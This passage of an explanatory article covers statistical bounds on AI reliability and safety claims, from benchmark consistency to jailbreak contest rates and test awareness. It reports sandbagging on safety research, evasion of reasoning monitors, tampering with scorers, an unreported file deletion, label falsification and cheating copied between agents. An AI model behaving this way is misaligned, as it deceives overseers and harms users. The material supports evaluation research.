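Outcome consistency is an example of how such a metric can be independent of accuracy. For each task, the researchers take the share of successful runs, double it, subtract one and square the result. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an agent approves a refund in three of five runs and denies it in the other two, the task scores 0.04. Over five runs, model A would score 1 and model B about 0.71, although their accuracy is the same.

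Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months while overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many were sensitive to reworded instructions.

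These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and include only 26 τ-bench tasks. On 26 tasks, the score of a model that behaved like model A would have a standard error of about 6 points. The results support the overall trend better than the ranking of any two models.

The researchers left safety out of their combined reliability score because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does serious damage in the other 1% would still get a high average. Datasheets avoid this problem by giving each property its own row, so a good value for one can't compensate for a bad value for another.

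### Tolerance intervals over task types

An average over questions can also hide a type of task that the model does badly. A tolerance interval calculated across task types addresses this. Its lower end is a score that at least a stated share of task types will reach, with a stated confidence. Hewlett-Packard used tolerance intervals to set pass limits for its instruments.

Suppose the 500 questions cover 50 task types, such as summarizing a contract or checking an invoice, with ten questions each. The evaluator calculates a score for each type and finds the lowest. If the 50 types are a random sample from a larger population of types, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at least 94% of that population would score no lower when tested in the same way. This is because a random sample of 50 has at least a 95% chance of including one of the lowest-scoring 6% of types. The method doesn't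 assume that scores follow a bell curve, which scores near 100% rarely do. Making the same claim about 95% of the population requires a sample of 59 types, and 99% requires 299.

For model B, the lowest of the 50 scores would be around 80%, because chance alone makes some types look worse than others. Model A's result depends on how its 50 failures are spread across the types. Every type scores 90% if each contains one failure, but if the failures fill five types completely, the lowest score is 0% and the tolerance interval provides no guarantee.

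Finding five types with a score of 0% is still useful. The developer could exclude them from the operating range, just as a chip maker excludes temperatures at which the part doesn't work from its recommended conditions. But it would then have to test the other 45 types on new questions before printing a limit for them, because choosing the types after seeing the results makes the remaining scores look better than they are.

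A developer could also offer a fixed list of task types and test all of them, so that it wouldn't need to infer anything about untested types. The results would look more like a datasheet, with a row and a lower bound for each type. But estimating the score for each of 50 types as precisely as the overall score in the example would take 500 questions per type, or 25,000 in total. Each bound would still apply only to the average score within its type.

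### Time horizons

METR fixes the success rate and reports how difficult a task the model can handle at that rate, whereas a benchmark report usually gives the success rate on a fixed set of tasks. An amplifier's bandwidth is defined in a similar way, as the frequency at which its gain falls to a stated level.

METR measures a task's difficulty by its length, meaning the time a human expert takes to complete it. It runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays horizons for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

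The two-hour figure resembles a typical value, and the 25-minute figure a more cautious one. A manager who assumed that two-hour tasks could safely be delegated would see about half of them fail. Even at 25 minutes, one attempt in five would fail on average.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and to time with human experts. If the fitted curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale of task length, extending GPT-5's two points gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but this extrapolates far beyond those points. Broken tasks would also distort a measured 99% horizon, since a model that truly fails one task in 100 will seem to fail twice as often if one more of the 100 has a faulty grader.

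The uncertainty grows as models approach the longest tasks in the set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer required to publish a figure it could defend would choose 5.3 hours, less than half the 12-hour estimate. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

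In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and reported that the abilities it tracks are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A long time horizon on tasks that software can grade is therefore poor evidence about work that depends on judgement, and a datasheet would have to list results for the two kinds of work separately.

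### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a margin to each answer instead of to the overall score. It works most simply with multiple-choice questions, where the model gives a probability to each option:

1. The evaluator runs the model on 500 questions with known answers. For each one, the misfit is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
2. The evaluator sorts the 500 misfits and takes the 451st smallest as the cut-off.
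3. For a new question, the system returns every option whose misfit is no higher than the cut-off. This may be one option, several or, occasionally, none.

The returned set will contain the right option at least 90% of the time. If the new question resembles the 500, its misfit is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined order, so the chance that it falls in the first 451 is 451 ÷ 501, or 90.02%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A model with poor probabilities returns larger sets, and in the worst case it returns all four options, which must include the right one but don't help identify it.

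The 90% is still an average, this time over questions. If 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard, the sets could contain the right option for 99% of the easy ones and only 54% of the hard ones. The 90% is also an average over the possible choices of test questions, so with one particular set of 500, the true rate could be a couple of points lower. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, the evaluator would use roughly the 462nd misfit instead of the 451st, which makes the returned sets larger. This stricter version is another tolerance interval.

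Free text is harder because nobody can list all the possible answers. Some versions of the method delete the least certain statements from an answer until the rest meet a chosen error rate, so the customer gets a shorter answer with fewer mistakes.

All these versions assume that future cases resemble the test cases, or more exactly, that a new case could have appeared anywhere among the old ones. This assumption can fail when the way people use the system changes. A customer has no instrument, like a thermometer, for checking whether this month's questions are still like the 500 in the test.

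### Output formats guaranteed by design

AI developers can use both of the chip makers' routes to a guarantee, design and screening, within narrow bounds.

Constrained decoding guarantees the format of an answer by design. Before the model picks each token, a program gives zero probability to every token that would break the required format, so the model can pick only from the rest. If the format allows only "approve" or "deny", followed by an amount from $0 to $500, the model can't write anything else, however unusual the request is.

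This guarantee covers every output and needs no test questions. It has few exceptions, such as a bug in the program or an output that reaches its length limit before it is complete. But it applies only to form, so the model can still approve a refund it should have denied. A strict format can even hide doubt, because a model that would have written "I don't know" has to choose a permitted answer unless the developer has included "unsure" as an option.

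In the running example, suppose 15 of model A's 50 failures are right answers in the wrong format. Constrained decoding could fix these and raise the model's score from 90% to 93%, but the other 35 answers would still be wrong even in the correct format.

Ordinary software around the model can guarantee limits on its actions in the same way. Pan and colleagues recommend passing every action with an outside effect through a separate program that the agent can't disable. Such a program could block any refund over $500 that a supervisor hasn't approved, but it wouldn't stop the agent from refunding $300 to a customer who had paid $200. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.

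### Screening answers

A developer can also check each answer and reject those that seem wrong. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right, and a checker accepts 99% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. For 10,000 answers, the result is:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Accepted | 8,910 | 100 | 9,010 |
| Rejected | 90 | 900 | 990 |

Of the accepted answers, 98.9% are correct, but the checker rejects 9.9% of all answers, including 90 correct ones. A chip factory can throw away a bad amplifier and ship the next one without the customer noticing, but each rejected answer leaves a question unanswered, and somebody has to deal with those 990 questions.

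The system could ask the model to try again, but whether this helps depends on the kind of model. With up to five attempts per question, model B answers almost every question, and 98.9% of the accepted answers are still right. Model A gets the same questions wrong every time. If the checker judges each attempt afresh, it will accept a wrong answer within five attempts on 41% of those questions, and only 95.6% of all accepted answers will be right. With unlimited attempts, that share would fall to 90%, the same as with no checker.

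The 98.9% also needs a guard band, because the developer has to estimate how often the checker accepts wrong answers. If the checker accepted five of 50 wrong answers in a test, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20%. Only 97.8% of the accepted answers would then be right, so 97.8% is the safer figure to print.

A bigger difference from factory testing is that the accuracy of the accepted answers depends on the accuracy of the answers going into the checker. If a customer asks harder questions and the model gets only 60% of them right, the same checker rejects more than a third of the answers, and 93.7% of those it accepts are right. Keysight's guard band doesn't have this problem, because a worse batch of instruments only leads to more rejections.

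Adding a second checker would raise the share of right answers to 99.9% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but they may well not be. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their error rates is invalid. If the second checker accepts the same 100 wrong answers as the first, it adds cost without raising the share of right answers.

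The model's own confidence is the checker that requires the fewest resources. A developer could ask the agent how sure it is and send the least certain cases to a person. On GAIA, this could modestly improve accuracy for most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

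Screening can support a true minimum when the checker makes no mistakes about the property being guaranteed. A proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, comes close. A developer that delivers only proofs that pass can guarantee that every one is valid, even if the model fails in 99 attempts out of 100. The customer still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted proved. Software tests give weaker assurance, because a program can pass all of them and fail on an input that nobody tried. For a legal letter or a medical answer, the checker is usually a person or another model, and the developer would have to publish the checker's error rate along with the score.

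## Can a developer guarantee a maximum for unsafe behaviour or dangerous ability?

A developer who wanted to fill in a "max" column for safety would have to rely mostly on testing, because no checker detects unsafe behaviour as reliably as a proof checker detects an invalid proof. Three figures could go in that column: how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, how often it misbehaves under deliberate attack, and how capable it is at something dangerous. Testing can support a statistical upper limit on misbehaviour in ordinary use. For attacks, it can support only a rate against a particular kind of attacker. For dangerous ability, a test result is a minimum, because someone else may get the model to do more than the evaluator did.

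### Misbehaviour in ordinary use

Suppose a developer tests a model in 3,000 independent situations, chosen at random from ordinary use, and it never misbehaves. Its true rate of misbehaviour could still be above zero. If the model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 – p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about –3. Statisticians therefore use 3 ÷ n, called the zero-failure bound, as a 95% upper limit on the rate. For 3,000 trials, the limit is about 1 in 1,000.

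If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A model with that failure rate would fail 1,000 times a day at a million uses a day, and it would still have a 5% chance of passing the test.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures a day at the limit, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
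| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

At ten cents a trial, 3 million trials would cost $300,000, which a large developer could afford. Finding 3 million different situations is harder, and repeating old ones adds little. If the 3,000 trials were 30 situations repeated 100 times, and the model always responds to a given situation in the same way, the developer has only 30 independent results and the upper limit is about 10%.

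The bound also helps interpret the 0% rate OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra going beyond its authorized target. The upper limit would be about 14% if that result came from 20 runs and 1.5% if it came from 200.

An evaluator also has to notice the failures. UK AISI uses a language model to read the full record of each run in its own evaluations and look for cheating. It checked this monitor against cheating that people had identified, and it treats the measured cheating rates as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches only three-quarters of failures, 3,000 runs without an alarm support an upper limit of 0.13% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%.

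### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Most models don't have a clean record. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent shouldn't. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

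GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A gap that large can't plausibly be due to chance, so a company choosing between the two for similar work has a clear reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% could easily be due to chance.

The 0.8% is an average over the 25 scenarios, so the rate in any one of them could be higher. Astra could have cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would see 25 times the published rate. Scenarios outside the test could be even worse. Even if the 25 were a random sample of all such scenarios, an evaluator could be 95% confident only that about 89% of the others are no worse than the worst one tested.

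The rate also depends on the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. A developer therefore can't assume that a limit measured with a mild prompt will hold with a strict one.

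Other agents can affect an agent's behaviour even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The zero-failure bound assumes independent trials, so it doesn't apply to agents that copy each other. A developer could test 3,000 agents working alone, find no cheating, and learn very little about what would happen after one agent in a team of 256 cheated.

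A developer could still publish a useful upper limit for ordinary use, such as "at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence, for one agent with this prompt on these types of task". This limit would apply only to an average, like the lower bounds on benchmark scores.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare risks without running millions of tests. They estimate the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a query, rather than recording only whether one answer was harmful. If that probability is one in 10,000, the model will almost always pass a single test, but if enough people ask the query, some of them will get a harmful answer.

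*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses these probabilities to forecast the riskiest query that users will send. The evaluator picks a risk threshold and finds the share of test queries, F, at or below it. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is 1 – Fⁿ. If 99.9% of queries are at or below the threshold, 100 new queries have about a 10% chance of including a riskier one. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 queries and to nearly 100% with 10,000.

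The researchers tried this on 309 queries, each in 25 wordings. They used 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts to make the forecast and the other 70% to represent deployment, and found that the estimates could model the risk of the unseen prompts. If they divided the wordings at random, though, most of the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of queries they had already measured, whereas real users would ask questions that nobody had measured in any wording.

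The formula can't forecast risks higher than any in the test set. To forecast those, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of once-in-a-century floods. The researchers fit a curve to the riskiest queries in a small test and extend it to the much larger number of queries expected in deployment.

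Small errors in the curve grow quickly the further it is extended. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000. If the highest risk rises tenfold with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of a million queries will have a 1% chance. If the risk instead rises fivefold each time, the chance will be about 0.1%, and if it rises twentyfold, 8%.

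The 2025 forecasts have no error estimates. The researchers list these as possible future work, along with checks on whether the test set captures the riskiest queries. The forecasts share a weakness with the six-sigma estimate of an amplifier's drift, which also relies on the shape of a curve where nobody has measured it. They also assume that future queries will resemble past ones. The researchers hope developers can ensure this by taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, and suggest updating the forecast during deployment.

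A rough forecast can still be a useful warning. If it shows the risk approaching 1%, a developer can add a safeguard before a wide release, even if the true figure would have been 0.1%.

Developers can also search deliberately for prompts that cause the behaviour. According to the 2025 paper, this can find failures too rare to come up in practice and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. But a failure that ordinary users would never come across may still matter if an attacker is looking for it.

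### Deliberate attack

If one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards, an ordinary user will probably never type it, but an attacker will look for it and can then use it every time. The zero-failure bound doesn't apply to attacks, because 3,000 failed attempts by one person put no limit on what a more skilled person could do. Anyone reporting an attack rate therefore needs to at least describe the attacker and give the number of attempts.

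Public contests show why the number of attempts matters. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with UK AISI in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would be:

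| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 3.4% (2025 average) | 29% | 97% | Practically 100% |
| 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | 70% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to work, but a particular attacker may never achieve some goals, however often they try. The middle row roughly matches a Towards AI summary of a red-teaming study on Gray Swan's platform, in which attacks succeeded against nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 attempts.

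Attackers also differ greatly in skill. Gray Swan's site lists contest totals of 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. An average over all participants understates the threat from the most skilled attackers.

Break rates depend on what counts as an attempt. In these totals, Gray Swan counts each message from a participant as one. In its separate tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, it reports the chance of a break within one attempt, which can span several messages. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates in those tests are 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. Because an attempt means something different in each case, GPT-6.1 Terra's 0.3% in the contest doesn't show that it is harder to break than GPT-6.2 Astra.

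Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 includes more of these details. According to Digital Applied, it reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's behaviour, with 200 attempts per scenario. A security engineer can therefore tell that the figure doesn't cover an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts. But it covers only the attacks that Anthropic tried, and a new type of attack could succeed far more often.

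For some kinds of harm, a developer can guarantee a maximum by limiting what an agent can do instead of predicting what it will do. For example, a separate program can block large refunds even if an attacker has full control of the agent, unless the attacker breaks that program too. This works only for actions that a simple rule can describe, and no simple rule can recognize every piece of dangerous advice.

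### Why a test of ability gives a minimum

A model's measured ability depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting it to show everything it can do, whereas an amplifier's offset doesn't depend on the skill of the engineer who measures it. Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks the ability, because the evaluators may have used a poor prompt or too few tokens. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, for example, the most capable models could complete much longer tasks when given a larger token budget.

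Users may have advantages that evaluators lacked, such as months of time and techniques invented after the test. If the developer has published the weights, users can also train the model further. An outside evaluator who can't switch off the safeguards measures the model and its safeguards together, so the result is weak evidence of what someone could do after bypassing them.

A model may also do less than its best. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had done this without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI framed it as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's underperformance.

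An evaluator who had seen only the safety-framed results would have underestimated Astra's performance by more than a third. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. A similar drop could occur in tests of dangerous ability, which these were not, because a request for help with a weapon gives a model at least as much reason for doubt. The model would then look less dangerous than it is. The 16% is also only a minimum, since another framing might have produced a higher score.

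Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade this kind of monitoring, mostly in tests that instructed them to. OpenAI has seen no evidence that the models hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But it may have missed such evidence by not looking in the right way, just as a test can miss an ability that a model has. Models can also recognize when they are being tested, which led the independent evaluator Apollo Research to doubt its own results for Astra, according to Transformer.

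### Safety margins and strong elicitation

A developer can make a sensible decision about releasing a model without a guarantee. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how some developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is helping people with a basic technical background create and use weapons of mass destruction. The developers then test for these abilities and use the results in decisions about release. In one kind of test, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators measure how much the model improves their success rate.

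Suppose a developer decides that a model would be intolerable if it raised the novices' success rate by 20 percentage points. With the best prompts and tools its staff can devise, the model raises the rate by 5 points. Better elicitation has added up to 10 points to earlier models' results after their release, so the developer allows for another 10. The total of 15 is below the threshold, so the developer releases the model and plans to test it again in three months.

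The 10 points work like a guard band but have a weaker basis. Keysight can heat an instrument to 55 °C and measure how its error changes, but this developer can only assume that future techniques will add no more than past ones did. Past gains also vary widely between tasks, as McFadyen and colleagues found with larger token budgets.

The resulting ceiling is most credible when the model falls far short of the threshold even after evaluators have switched off its safeguards and trained it for the task. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw access if someone discovers a better elicitation technique, but one that has published the weights can do neither and so needs a much wider margin. In both cases, the developer should label the figure as the highest result found so far, not as a maximum, and include the date and a description of the elicitation.

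### The perplexity proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a measure of progress that avoids much of the elicitation problem. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor has a lower value. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Measuring perplexity requires only a sample of text, with no clever prompts.

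David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training* (2026) quotes a post in which Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in prediction. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

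On December 4, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The main drawback is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to do things like solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability:

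| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most, so perplexity has the same problem as an ability test. It is also a worse stand-in than Comlinear's cheap amplifier test, because reinforcement learning can raise a model's ability while its loss stays the same.

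The other two drawbacks concern how developers would respond to a limit. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone could also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

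Comparing companies is difficult too. Manheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.67, so the second seems much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to measure loss on the same text.

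Supporters don't claim that perplexity is a complete measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it useful even though OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural metric for limits. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, so a company that stayed within a limit still wouldn't know which dangerous abilities it had avoided.

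In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If that pattern held elsewhere, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks it may not hold for the leading closed models, especially if companies could improve them only through later training and more computing time per answer.

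A perplexity limit would be more like an absolute maximum rating than a guaranteed limit, because it would set how far the developer could go in pretraining without guaranteeing the customer anything about the model's behaviour. Kaplan would combine loss with a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the figures. The capability score and the evasion tests would again depend on elicitation, so a limit based on them would still need a margin for abilities the auditors failed to elicit.

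## When does deployment differ too much from testing for a limit to carry over?

A tested limit helps a customer only if it holds in the customer's conditions. The maker applies the limit to a set of conditions called the operating range. For the limit to carry over from testing to deployment, someone has to list the conditions that affect the result, measure them while the product is running, and show that they fall within the range the maker tested.

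An engineer can use a thermometer and a voltmeter to check that an OPAx990 amplifier is operating within its specified range, and can add a sensor that shuts the circuit down at 125 °C, the top of its temperature range. A company using a language model can measure a request's length, its language and the number of tools it involves, but the model may fail on one short English request and succeed on the next. The company needs to know whether a new task resembles the tasks in the test, and it has no reliable way to measure that.

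Similarity between test and deployment conversations can be measured, but similar content does not guarantee similar results. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared real conversations with a customer-service agent at the Brazilian bank Nubank with conversations in which a language model played the customer. They used two simulators, a commercial product called Snowglobe and a simpler one of their own. They converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared the averages. For all four versions of the agent, the conversations from both simulators were closer to the real ones than a set of off-topic conversations was. Yet the version that did best with real customers came last of the four when tested with the simpler simulator.

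### Tests that go out of date

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, was the standard measure of coding ability for about a year and a half. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and an agent succeeds if its fix passes the project's tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training.

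Progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that rejected working solutions. If those tests accepted only the original fix, an agent that could repair every bug would score only about 84% unless it had memorized the original fixes. Near that ceiling, a higher score could therefore reflect more memorization.

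OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later found many broken tasks in it too. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Publishing a benchmark can also affect the next model. Component makers don't have this problem in the same form, because measuring an amplifier's offset doesn't affect the amplifiers the factory makes next year.

Even a sound test may measure something narrower than the customer's work. METR (2026) asked whether project maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, would accept AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. At that rate, an agent that scored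 60% would produce an acceptable fix for only about 30% of the tasks.

A developer couldn't turn this into a guard band by halving every score, because that correction also depends on test conditions that go out of date. The agents in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Newer agents, or agents with a reviewer, may lose much less than half.

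### People who don't follow the script

Test scripts also differ from the way people use a product. NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) therefore included field testing in its pilot, alongside model tests and red-teaming, so that people would use an application much as they would in normal life. One of the pilot's scenarios was an application that discusses television series without giving away the plot. An evaluator's script might ask outright how a series ends, whereas a viewer might ask whether a character is worth getting attached to.

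In Nubank's data, simulated customers tended to write more than real ones. In 89.0% of real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 22.4% of Snowglobe's simulated conversations. About 0.1% of real customers wrote 200 words or more, compared with 14.9% of simulated ones. An agent that had trouble with short requests could do well in simulation and badly with real customers.

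Alcobaça and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between failure scores in simulation and in real use. This evidence is limited because it covers only four versions of the agent, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The largest gap was for the worst version, which had a failure score of 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 with real customers. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions, but it didn't use the bank's real systems, so it couldn't reveal, for example, that an order for a new card hadn't gone through.

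Developers with many users can instead take their test cases from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers start with users' conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and can later compare the forecast with the real rate.

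The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and several GPT-5 models. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer using a fivefold guard band would have printed a maximum of 8.5, and the real rate would have been about four times that limit.

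That error may be fixable. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real service, and estimate that without those differences the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. A guard band of that size would be practical. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the current forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. But across all 20 kinds, the predicted rates were no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it.

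Replays also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

### Models that recognize tests

Being tested is itself a condition, and it is absent in deployment. This difference matters mainly if models can detect it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations were much harder to distinguish from real ones.

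Newer models more often mention that they may be in a test. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI's card for the model includes the results. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to an OpenAI summary quoted by Mowshowitz, who argues that a newer model with an unchanged score may therefore have got worse.

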